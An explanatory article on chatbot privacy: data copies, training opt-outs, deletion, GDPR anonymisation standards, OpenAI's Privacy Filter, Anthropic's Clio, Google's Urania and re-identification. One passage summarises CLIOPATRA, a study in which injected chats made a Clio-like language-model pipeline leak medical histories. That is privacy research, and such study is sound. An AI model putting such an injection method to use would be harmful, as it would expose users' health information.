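# Privacy Controls in Consumer AI Chatbots: Separating Identity from Conversations, Opting Out of Training, and Deletion

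## What happens to a message after it is sent to a chatbot?

The models behind AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run mostly on the companies' servers rather than on the user's phone or computer, so each message goes to the company, which stores it. Most of these companies also train new models on the conversations unless the user opts out. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers over many examples until it handles similar text better.

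Privacy controls limit what a company does with stored conversations. The main ones are identity removal, which separates a conversation from the person who wrote it; the training opt-out, a setting or request that keeps a user's conversations out of the training data; and deletion. One message creates multiple copies and traces that users rarely see, and no single control reaches all of them.

### The path of one message

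Suppose Maria Keller, a vet in a fictional town, has had a blood test. She signs in to a chatbot on her phone, attaches the lab report and types, "I'm Maria Keller, the only vet in Westerholm, and my ferritin came back at 9. Is that dangerous?" Ferritin is a protein whose level in the blood indicates how much iron the body has stored.

The company knows a good deal about her before any software reads the question. Her account record may hold her name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and past transactions, all of which OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists under account information. An account identifier, the internal number or key for her account, links the new message to that record. Her phone also sends its IP address (the number other machines use to reach it on the internet), its device identifiers and the time of the request. The company can work out her rough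 location from the IP address. Much of this ends up in server logs, the running records of what the company's machines did. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists crash reports and debugging information. Even without the question, a log entry can show that a particular phone was talking to a chatbot at two in the morning. If she signs out, Google stops associating the data with an account but still processes the IP address and browser type.

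The model writes its answer, and the company saves the question, answer and any attachment in the chat history. The list of past chats in the app is only the visible part of what the company stores. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that the user deletes disappears from the history immediately and from back-end storage later. Companies also keep backup copies in case something breaks. Google gives possible system failure as one reason for briefly holding even chats that never enter a user's history. An attached laboratory report usually carries the patient's full name and date of birth, so a user who carefully leaves her name out of the question may still send it in the attachment.

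Meanwhile, automated programs called safety classifiers score the exchange for signs of misuse. A question about iron levels most likely won't be flagged, but one about overdoses might be. If a chat is flagged, the company stores both the flagged text and its score. Anthropic keeps the score longer than the text.

Many assistants also have a memory, which saves facts from one chat for use in later ones. Maria's might now include a note that she is a vet with low iron. The note is shorter than the sentence she typed, easier to search and arguably more sensitive, even though it doesn't keep her wording. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats in this way.

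Employees or contractors read and rate some conversations. OpenAI says it allows this access to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Google's reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to train its models. Both companies advise users not to enter anything sensitive that they would not want a reviewer to see, but people do share sensitive information with chatbots, including blood test results.

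Another copy may go into the training data. OpenAI (2025) says it first separates conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information, and it has built a tool that masks personal details in training data. The trained model consists of numbers, which Maria's question may have changed slightly, and contains no file with the question in it. Anthropic states that changing the settings later does not alter models it has already trained.

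Finally, parts of the message may leave the company. Some go to contractors, such as hosting firms, that work on the company's instructions. Others go to services with their own rules. If Maria lets the assistant search the web or email her clinic for an appointment, the search engine and the email provider may hold information about her ferritin. Google notes that deleting activity in Gemini does not delete what other apps have already received from Gemini.

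### Why companies want the data and why users may object

OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that training on conversations helps its models become more accurate, better at solving users' specific problems, and safer and more capable in general. This is reasonable because real users ask things that no test designer thought of. If a model confuses the units in which two laboratories report ferritin, the mistake will show up in a real chat.

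Companies also use chats for purposes less related to improving their models. Google uses them to fix bugs, trace failures, detect fraud and update its safety classifiers. Engineers can hardly fix a wrong answer without seeing the chat that produced it. More recently, OpenAI has begun using chats for advertising. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says that past chats help determine which ads appear for users of its free and cheapest paid plans who have personalised ads switched on. OpenAI does not share the conversations with advertisers, and Google does not currently use Gemini chats for ads.

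Maria may accept some of these uses and not others. She sent her question to get an answer, and having a stranger read it or a company use it in a commercial product years later serves a different purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. It also prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Messages can also contain information about people who never used the chatbot. If Maria had asked about her mother's test, her mother's health information would have entered the same systems without her mother's agreement.

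Users have another reason to object before their chats are used for training. A company can delete a chat from a history list at any time, but removing it from a trained model is harder.

### Which control reaches which copy

The table shows which of the copies described above each of the three controls usually affects. It simplifies the published practices of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which differ in detail.

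| Copy or trace | Removing identity | Training opt-out | Deleting the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account record | No | No | No; the user must delete the account |
| Chat history and its stored copies | No; the link to the account stays | No | Yes, after a delay |
| Server logs and backups | Not as a rule | No | In part; usage records may stay |
| Safety scores and flagged chats | Not as a rule | No | Often not |
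| Memory | No | No | Varies; the user may have to delete memories separately |
| Copies for human review | Often, before outside reviewers see them | Stops review for model improvement, not for safety | Often not, once a reviewer has the chat |
| Training data | Yes, before training | Yes, for future training | Varies; finished models stay as they are |
| Outside services | No | No | No; each service has its own rules |

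Turning off training does not delete anything, as OpenAI tells its users, and history, logs and safety checks continue as before. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. A temporary chat, which Claude calls an incognito chat, stays out of both the history and the training data, but the company still stores it for a short period.

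Users opt out of training and delete chats themselves, but companies carry out the identity removal in the first column, using their own methods and usually without offering a setting to control it. Google says that a user's Gemini settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data. Users therefore depend heavily on what the companies mean by words like "de-identified" and "anonymised".

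### Pseudonymised, de-identified and anonymised

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. A personal identifier is a piece of data that points to someone, such as a name, an email address or a phone number. Here is what may become of Maria's line when a company deals with the identifiers in different ways:

- As typed: "I'm Maria Keller, the only vet in Westerholm, and my ferritin came back at 9."
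- Pseudonymised: "I'm Person 4471, the only vet in Place 12, and my ferritin came back at 9." A separate file records who Person 4471 is and where Place 12 lies.
- De-identified: "I'm NAME, the only vet in Westerholm, and my ferritin came back at 9." The company has removed the name and the account identifier and kept no key.
- Anonymised: "About 2 per cent of this month's health questions concerned low iron."

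Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes and keeps the key separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, recommends it for reducing risk while still allowing the person to be identified when necessary. Its *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) gives an example close to Maria's case. Quality-control staff at a company with a medical advice app check the advice using pseudonymised records. If they find that a patient received wrong advice, they pass the pseudonym and a message to a team that can look up the user and send a warning. The team could not do this with either of the last two versions of Maria's line.

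Pseudonymised data remain personal data because they can be linked back to a person, and the EDPB's 2025 guide says this holds even when a different party has the key. In September 2025, however, the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same pseudonymised dataset can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). A chatbot company that sends coded chats to outside reviewers may not benefit from this ruling, because the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take the view that a contractor working on a company's behalf must judge the data from that company's position. If the company can identify Maria, the data are personal for the contractor as well.

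Companies usually call the removal of account and personal identifiers from chats "de-identification." It provides less anonymity than the word suggests. Anyone in Westerholm can tell who wrote the third version, even without a name. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. "Vet" and "Westerholm" together identify the writer in the same way. The label still matters because, as Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining de-identification*, the purpose of de-identifying data is legal rather than technical, and data that identify a person are regulated.

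Anonymisation is the demanding standard. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody relevant can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB's draft reads "means" broadly enough to include a web search or hiring a specialist, and the people it thinks may do the identifying include neighbours and colleagues. The risk need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. The draft offers three tests:

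- whether any record has a unique combination of features
- whether someone could link it to other data about the same person
- whether someone could infer something specific and meaningful about an individual from it

Data that pass all of the tests count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. Anonymising a large collection of chats is hard because it has to work for everyone in the collection. If it fails for a few people like Maria, the company must treat the whole collection as personal data unless it handles the parts separately.

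The draft also tells companies not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if individuals can still be identified. The industry commonly uses these terms more loosely. OpenAI's US policy describes de-identified data as data that no longer identify the user, and promises not to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. This promise is useful, but it binds only the company, and the text remains just as recognisable to anyone else who obtains it.

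### Privacy by default

Few people change their settings, so a service's defaults determine how it handles most users' messages. Privacy by default is the principle that the most protective setting applies unless the user chooses otherwise. The European Union included a version of this principle in Article 25 of the GDPR.

The first paragraph, on data protection by design, requires a controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) to build safeguards into its systems when planning and running them. It gives pseudonymisation as an example and lets the controller weigh the available technology, the cost and the risks to people. The second paragraph says that, by default, a controller may process only the personal data "necessary for each specific purpose". This limits how much data it collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and who can see them. The default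 must not make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people. The third paragraph allows a controller to use an approved certification as part of its proof of compliance.

Article 25 applies to both small firms and multinationals, including their systems that predate the regulation. It does not require any particular technique. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), the measures must be effective for the processing in question, and the company must be able to demonstrate that they are. A company may consider cost when choosing among measures, but high cost does not excuse it from having any.

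The text does not make clear whether this forbids a chatbot from training on conversations by default. If the purpose is to answer Maria, training on her question is clearly unnecessary. But a company can argue that improving its models is a separate purpose with its own legal basis, and that chats are necessary for that purpose. It then has to be decided whether the second purpose is legitimate and whether less data would be enough, and the wording about defaults does not readily answer either question.

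### Personal and business accounts

OpenAI's default setting on sharing data for training depends on the type of account. On personal plans, including paid ones, sharing is on until the user switches it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. It is off by default for business and education plans and for the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

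Part of the explanation is legal. When Maria uses her personal account, the chatbot company decides what happens to her data, which makes it the controller. When a hospital buys the same chatbot for its doctors, the hospital normally decides, and the chatbot company becomes a processor, handling data on the hospital's behalf. If the company trained its own models on patients' questions, it would be using the data for its own purposes. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy therefore does not cover content that the company processes for business customers. Its contracts with those customers govern that content instead.

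Commercial pressure also favors stronger privacy terms for organizations than for individuals. Hospitals, banks and law firms owe confidentiality to their patients and clients, have lawyers who read contracts, and can buy elsewhere. An individual either accepts the standard terms or does not use the service. Paying for a personal subscription does not by itself change this, since the subscriber is still a consumer.

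Administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace may be able to read what employees write in it, so a question about ferritin could reach the employer even though it stays out of the training data. Similarly, if Maria asks her question in a health app that uses OpenAI's models through the API, OpenAI does not train on it by default, but the app's developer may also keep a copy under its own terms.

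## How do companies separate conversations from the people who wrote them?

Companies have five main methods: cutting a chat's link to the user's account, masking names and numbers in the text, making details less specific, releasing only summaries of many chats, and adding random noise to those summaries so that no single chat affects them much. Each method generally protects privacy more than the one before it but keeps less of the conversation. A company can use the strongest methods to learn how many people ask about blood tests. But to train a model on Maria Keller's question about her ferritin, or to have someone judge the answer, it needs the text itself and has to rely on the weaker methods.

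### Cutting the link to the account

The company's database stores Maria's message with her account identifier. When the company copies the message into another dataset, it can leave out the identifier or replace it with a random code that stays the same for all of her chats.

The code lets engineers see that one person asked about iron in March and tiredness in May, count how many different people raise a subject, and find Maria's chats again if she objects to their use. But chats that share a code reveal more together than they do apart, since one may mention her job and another her town. Leaving out the identifier avoids this but makes her chats hard to find later. Google says it keeps chats that outside reviewers have already seen, even when a user deletes her activity, because they are no longer connected to her account.

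Neither version changes the words, so if Maria typed her name, it is still there. As long as the original remains in her chat history, anyone who can search both datasets can match the two copies by their wording, so it matters a good deal who inside the company has access to which data.

### Masking names and numbers in the text

Software has to find identifiers in the text before it can remove them. Traditional tools use simple pattern rules, which catch most email addresses and phone numbers because an email address contains an @ sign and a phone number has a predictable run of digits. Names are harder to find because they don't follow a fixed pattern. A tool that relied on a list of surnames would miss the rare ones and mask some ordinary words, such as the German word for cellar, which is also Maria's surname.

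In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small language model that uses context to find identifiers. Developers can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, so the unmasked text doesn't have to leave those machines. The model can process up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for a long document.

The filter first gives every token a label. OpenAI started from an ordinary language model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. It replaced the part that predicts text with one that assigns labels, and trained the model to use the words on both sides of each token. In Maria's message, the "I'm" before "Maria Keller" and the job after it both suggest a person and not a cellar. The labels cover eight categories:

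- names of private persons
- private addresses
- private email addresses
- private phone numbers
- private web addresses
- private dates
- account numbers, including bank and credit card numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to a service

Each label also records the token's position. Under a common scheme called BIOES, a token can begin an identifier, be inside it, end it, be a whole identifier by itself, or be outside any identifier. Eight categories with four positions each, plus "outside", make 33 possible labels.

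The next step, span decoding, turns the labels into stretches of text to mask. Privacy Filter uses a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the sequence of labels with the best combined score among those that follow the rules. One rule is that a name that begins must also end. If the software chose the most likely label for each token separately, it could mark "Maria" as the beginning of a name but leave the name without an end because "outside" scored slightly higher for "Keller". With Viterbi, strong evidence that "Maria" begins a name can lead the software to include "Keller" in it.

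In OpenAI's example, a business email about a product launch, the filter masks the sender's and recipient's names, an email address and a phone number. It also masks the launch date and a project file number, which are not obviously personal. In Maria's message, it would probably mask her name and might mask Westerholm as an address, though a town's name alone is a borderline case. None of the eight categories covers a person's job or a blood value. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool.

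Such a filter can be measured by its precision, the share of masked items that really were identifiers, and its recall, the share of identifiers that it masked. On the public benchmark PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI measured 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall. After correcting errors in the benchmark's labels, it measured 96.79% and 98.08%. The rise in precision suggests that many apparent false alarms were real identifiers missing from the original labels. Recall matters more for privacy, because a missed identifier may expose someone, while an unnecessary mask only makes the text a little less useful.

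Even with a recall of 98.08%, the filter can leave identifiers in many chats, because a chat often contains more than one. Maria's lab report might include her name, date of birth, patient number, phone number and doctor's name. If the filter catches each one with a probability of 0.9808 and its misses are independent, it catches all five with a probability of 0.9808⁵, or about 0.908. At least one identifier would then remain in about 9% of such reports.

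A filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname at the top of a page is likely to miss it again further down, so misses probably cluster in the same documents. This would mean fewer affected documents but more misses in each, and the misses would be concentrated on people whose names were rare in the training data. OpenAI says performance may vary across languages, scripts and naming conventions.

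These figures also don't measure how well OpenAI cleans ChatGPT conversations, because they are for the released model and the company internally uses a different version that it has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). Benchmark text also differs from real chat, where people misspell names, change language halfway through a sentence and write things like "my sister at the bakery". OpenAI says the filter can mask too much or too little when there is little context, especially in short texts, and many chat messages are short.

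Another of OpenAI's tests shows how much the type of text matters. On material from a specialised field, a small amount of fine-tuning on similar material raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54% to 96%. So OpenAI's internal version may handle chats much better than the released one would, but the benchmark result doesn't establish that.

### Making details coarser

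Masking removes a detail entirely, while coarsening replaces it with a less exact version. A date of birth can become a year, and a ferritin value of 9 can become "low". The coarsened text stays useful for many purposes, and more people fit the description.

In Gemini, Google separates conversations from users' precise locations. By default, Gemini estimates the user's general area from the IP address or from a home or work address in the Google account. With permission, it can also use the phone's precise location, for example to find the nearest coffee shop. Google says it does not save this precise location in the user's Gemini activity, only a general area larger than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Outside cities, the area is usually much larger because users are more spread out.

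The 1,000-user requirement provides most of the protection, because three square kilometres of a city centre may hold tens of thousands of people, while the same area around Westerholm might hold one farm. This resembles k-anonymity, a standard under which each person in a dataset must look the same as at least k − 1 others. Here k would be 1,000, but only for location. Other details could still identify someone, such as their job if they are the only vet among those 1,000 users.

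Storing a less precise location also doesn't change the text of the chat. Google notes that a prompt or response may itself refer to a place, as when someone asks for nearby restaurants and the response names the city. Maria typed "Westerholm" in her message, so storing a larger area alongside it hides very little.

### Releasing only summaries of many chats

Some questions don't require anyone to read individual chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people use Claude for and to spot misuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a large sample of conversations into descriptions of groups. Maria's question would go through it roughly as follows:

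1. A language model reads the chat and extracts a few attributes, such as its language and topic. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information, so the topic might become "the user asks whether a low ferritin result is dangerous".
2. Another model converts this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle.
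3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. One person with a hundred chats about the same rare disease therefore can't form a cluster alone.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit private information. Maria's chat might end up under "Explain blood test results related to iron".
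5. A further model checks the summaries, and Clio removes clusters that contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories, and analysts explore them on a map.

Analysts see only summaries of the chats. Anthropic's definition of private information covers not just names and numbers but anything that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. "The only vet in Westerholm" should therefore not appear in a summary, even though it names nobody.

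To test whether the summaries were accurate, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94% of them into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran the system on 5,000 real Claude conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and Anthropic has used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam.

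The privacy result is encouraging, but it applies to ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make the system leak. Clio's protection depends heavily on language models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer of protection is perfect, but argue that several imperfect layers together reduce errors to a level they could not detect.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this argument by attacking a local copy of Clio. The researchers mixed invented medical chats, which served as targets, with real chats from a public dataset. The attacker could add conversations to the data and knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom. In the most favourable setting for the attacker, the attack recovered the medical history from 65% of the target chats, and the information it extracted was almost always correct. Clio's built-in privacy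 check missed major leaks. With larger datasets of up to 100,000 chats, the attack succeeded less often, but the information it did extract was just as accurate.

When the researchers reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and described changes it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, however, it presented a pilot that gives outside researchers access to Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published the pilot's summaries. As part of the pilot, Anthropic had an outside team try to break the system's privacy and reported that the team could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this test didn't consider people who could exploit the wider access, such as a researcher's acquaintance who knows what a study will cover and adds chats to influence it.

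Much of this disagreement is about practicality. An attacker would have to get enough chats into the right sample of Claude conversations, possibly millions of them. Annamalai and colleagues think this is less far-fetched than it sounds, but nobody has shown the attack working on Anthropic's live system. The risk is probably small for most users because the attack is laborious, though a clever enough shortcut could change that. Differential privacy tries to remove this uncertainty.

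### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a company releases. Suppose a company wants to publish how many chats last month were about low iron, and the true number is 412 with Maria's chat and 411 without it. If the company published the exact number, someone who already knew about the other 411 could work out that Maria's chat was about low iron too. So the company adds or subtracts a random amount, usually small, and publishes, say, 409, which could easily have come from either total.

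Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a single additional record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Under this formula, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε and δ were both 0, no record would affect the output, so the output would be useless.

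The iron example shows where the factor comes from. With a common type of noise, the probability of an error of n chats is proportional to e^(−εn). If the published number is 409, the error is 3 if the true number is 412, which includes Maria's chat, and 2 if it is 411, which does not. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^(−2ε) divided by e^(−3ε), which is e^ε. For ε = 1, the published number is about 2.7 times as likely if Maria's chat is missing as if it is included. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her chat was in the data could lower that estimate to about 27%, but no further. This limit holds no matter how much the person already knows about her or how clever the analysis is.

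The guarantee is weak for larger values of ε. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so in the worst case the same person could go from 50% to more than 99% certainty. Actual leakage may be far below this upper limit, but "differentially private" means little without the value of ε.

Liu and colleagues, who work at Google Research, applied the idea to chatbot conversations. Kairouz, one of the researchers who attacked Clio, is also one of Urania's authors. The system resembles Clio but limits each chat's influence at the points where information passes from the conversations to the output:

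1. A language model summarises each chat, and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means calculates the cluster centres. It releases only the centres, because a list of which chat belongs where would reveal individual records.
3. The system assigns each chat to its nearest centre and adds noise to the size of each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold.
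4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of chats. It can choose only from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
6. A language model writes the cluster's summary from these keywords alone, without seeing any chats.

The advantage over Clio is that the guarantee doesn't depend on whether a model follows its instructions. Whatever the model does in step 4, one chat can add at most five keywords to the counts. In step 6, the model can't reveal Maria's name because it never receives it. Differential privacy also has a property called post-processing, which means that once a result satisfies the definition, no further calculation can weaken the protection unless it uses the original data again.

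Each part of the system uses up some ε, and the amounts add up. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, clustering used 2, while keyword counts, cluster sizes and the creation of the keyword list used 1 each, for a total of 5. The table compares the settings on a public collection of chats. Topic overlap measures how well the topics match those from a simplified imitation of Clio without differential privacy. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred Urania's summary to the imitation's.

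| Setting | Total ε | Topic overlap | AI judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0.907 | Not tested |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

Stronger protection clearly removes a lot of detail. Between the loosest and the strictest setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and most of the original topics disappeared. The AI judge's preference for Urania is doubtful, because when a model scored the summaries from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the chat under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice such losses of detail more readily.

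The researchers also checked for leaks by running both systems repeatedly on 100 artificial chats, with one sensitive medical chat present in half of the 200 runs. They then used a simple detector to judge from the summaries whether the medical chat had been there. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the imitation of Clio. This is weak evidence that Urania leaks less, because with so few runs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04. The test also used ε = 21, at which the formula allows a factor of more than a billion, so it provides little evidence about the mathematical guarantee. Urania's main advantage is its proof, which is only meaningful at settings where the summaries are currently quite vague.

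The guarantee also protects only one conversation at a time, so someone who has discussed the same illness in forty chats gets much less protection than someone who mentioned it once. Liu and colleagues leave protection across all of a user's conversations to future work. The guarantee covers only the published summaries, and the company still holds the original chats and processes them with its models.

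### What human reviewers see

Clio and Urania are of little help when a company wants a person to rate an answer, because the reviewer has to read what the user asked to judge whether the response was accurate, too flattering or harmful. For human review, companies therefore rely mostly on removing the link to the user's account and masking parts of the text. Human review predates today's chatbots. In 2019, journalists reported that contractors for Apple and Amazon listened to recordings from the voice assistants Siri and Alexa.

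The most detailed recent account is Cox's (2026) *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation of ChatGPT for the technology news site 404 Media, based on leaked documents and real prompts. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations, sometimes from beginning to end, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, but some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

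The reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that the summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live. This partly undoes the removal of the account identifier. Without the summary, a reviewer of the chat about ferritin would know only what Maria wrote in it. The summary could add that she treats farm animals, is preparing for a divorce and lives in northern Germany, none of which the filter's categories clearly cover. Reviewers need to see what information the model had to judge a personalised answer, but the summary also gives these strangers a short profile of the user.

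OpenAI replied that it uses Privacy Filter to try to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. 404 Media also asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin, OpenAI didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. In the EU, telling users matters even if the contractors can't identify anyone, because, as Constantin notes, the court in *EDPS v SRB*, the 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data, judged the duty to inform people from the position of the company that collects the data.

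Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action, which asks a court to let them sue on behalf of other users. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's use of contractors is not really in doubt, so the dispute will probably be about what OpenAI told its users and what they agreed to.

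In 2025, four contractors for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Business Insider that they had seen more direct identifiers in users' conversations with Meta's AI, including real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users also sent selfies and explicit photos. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) retells their accounts for Fortune. The contractors had worked on similar projects for other technology companies and said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's. Four people's impressions can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that names reached reviewers. A filter that only labels words would also leave faces in photos identifiable.

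Meta told Smith that it limits the personal information contractors see, has strict rules on access and instructs contractors on how to handle the information they do see. It added that contractors working on personalising its AI may see certain personal information, in line with its privacy policies. Rules against misuse may deter a contractor from passing on a phone number, but they don't prevent the contractor from reading it.

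Google says that it disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. The data that come with a reviewed chat can include the user's language, device type, location information and feedback. Gemini also takes screenshots when it operates other apps on an Android phone, for instance to order a taxi, and these may include anything visible in the app. If the user has left the "Keep activity" setting on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots to help improve Google's services. By default, Google doesn't use audio recordings, videos or shared screens from Gemini's live conversations to improve its services.

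Anthropic also has people review chats to improve its models. According to Constantin, the company says it reviews chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first.

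## Can a conversation without a name still be traced to its author?

A conversation without a name can sometimes be traced to its author, in any of three ways. The text may still contain a name, email address or other personal identifier that the filter missed. A few ordinary facts, such as a job and a town, may together fit only one person. Or someone may link several chats by the same writer, or match a chat with something the writer has published. Identifying the writer in any of these ways is called re-identification. It used to take a patient investigator. Language models can now do much of this investigation for a few dollars, though researchers have mostly tested them on people who are unusually easy to find.

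### Identifiers left in the text

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. Its makers gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to share the chats, and ran Microsoft's masking tool, Presidio, on the text before releasing it. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) reports that a second, commercial detector flagged some kind of identifier in more than 70% of a sample of about 5,000 English conversations.

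That figure overstates the danger because the detector counted the names of organisations and of people who may have been fictional, and mistook bits of program code for web addresses. Email and home addresses were among the rarest finds, but when the researchers checked the rarer categories by hand, nearly all the labels were correct, including one for a passport number, and many of the identifiers belonged to real people. Identifiers also turned up where users might not think they were disclosing anything, such as in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Someone who wants a letter translated will often paste in the whole letter, including the names of the sender and recipient.

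Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive subject that identifier filters don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. These details may not reveal who the writer is, but a stranger who identified the writer would learn them. WildChat isn't a representative sample of chatbot use. Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that the way it offered access may have attracted more sensitive or forbidden requests than usual.

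### Ordinary facts that add up

Suppose a de-identified chat includes the sentence "I'm a nurse in Norderau", followed by the name of the writer's rare illness. Norderau is a fictional town of 100,000 people in a district of 500,000. The illness affects 1 person in 2,000, the highest rate at which the EU still counts an illness as rare.

| Fact | Share of people it fits | People left | Assumption |
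|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | All | 500,000 | The attacker already knows the district |
| Lives in Norderau | 1 in 5 | 100,000 | "In Norderau" means living there, not just working there |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 50 | 2,000 | Nurses are as common in Norderau as elsewhere |
| Has the illness | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | Nurses get the illness as often as other people |

The last row is an average for any 2,000 nurses. The writer is one of them and has the illness, so the calculation applies to the other 1,999, of whom about one would be expected to have it too. There is a 37% chance that none of the others has it and a 2% chance that more than three do. The sentence therefore almost always fits between one and four people.

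The assumptions may be wrong in either direction. A large hospital could double the number of nurses in the town, which would leave an average of two other candidates instead of one. An illness that forces people to give up nursing would leave fewer than one on average. One more detail, such as the writer's age, would usually be enough to single out the writer.

This arithmetic shows how few people fit the description, but not who they are. There is no public list of people with the illness, so a stranger might only be able to narrow the writer down to the 2,000 nurses. A colleague who knows about the diagnosis would recognise the writer at once. Strangers can identify people much more easily from facts that are on public lists, such as electoral rolls. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.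 *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as its starting point.

Language models can infer personal facts that writers don't state. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users, about eleven comments per person, and asked them to guess eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. The researchers had labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. The first guess of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched their labels 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

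Masking gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool had removed places, dates, ages and organisations from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Masking reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points for the attributes that people had found easiest to spot, but by less than 8 points for the hardest, presumably because the text had contained little to mask. GPT-4 inferred only attributes, not names, but such attributes can be used in a calculation like the one about the nurse.

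### Linking texts by the same person

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries by some 650,000 of its users, for researchers. It had replaced each username with a number, which kept each person's searches over three months together. Within days, two reporters from The New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold and houses sold in her neighbourhood. She had also searched for "numb fingers". AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but copies had already spread.

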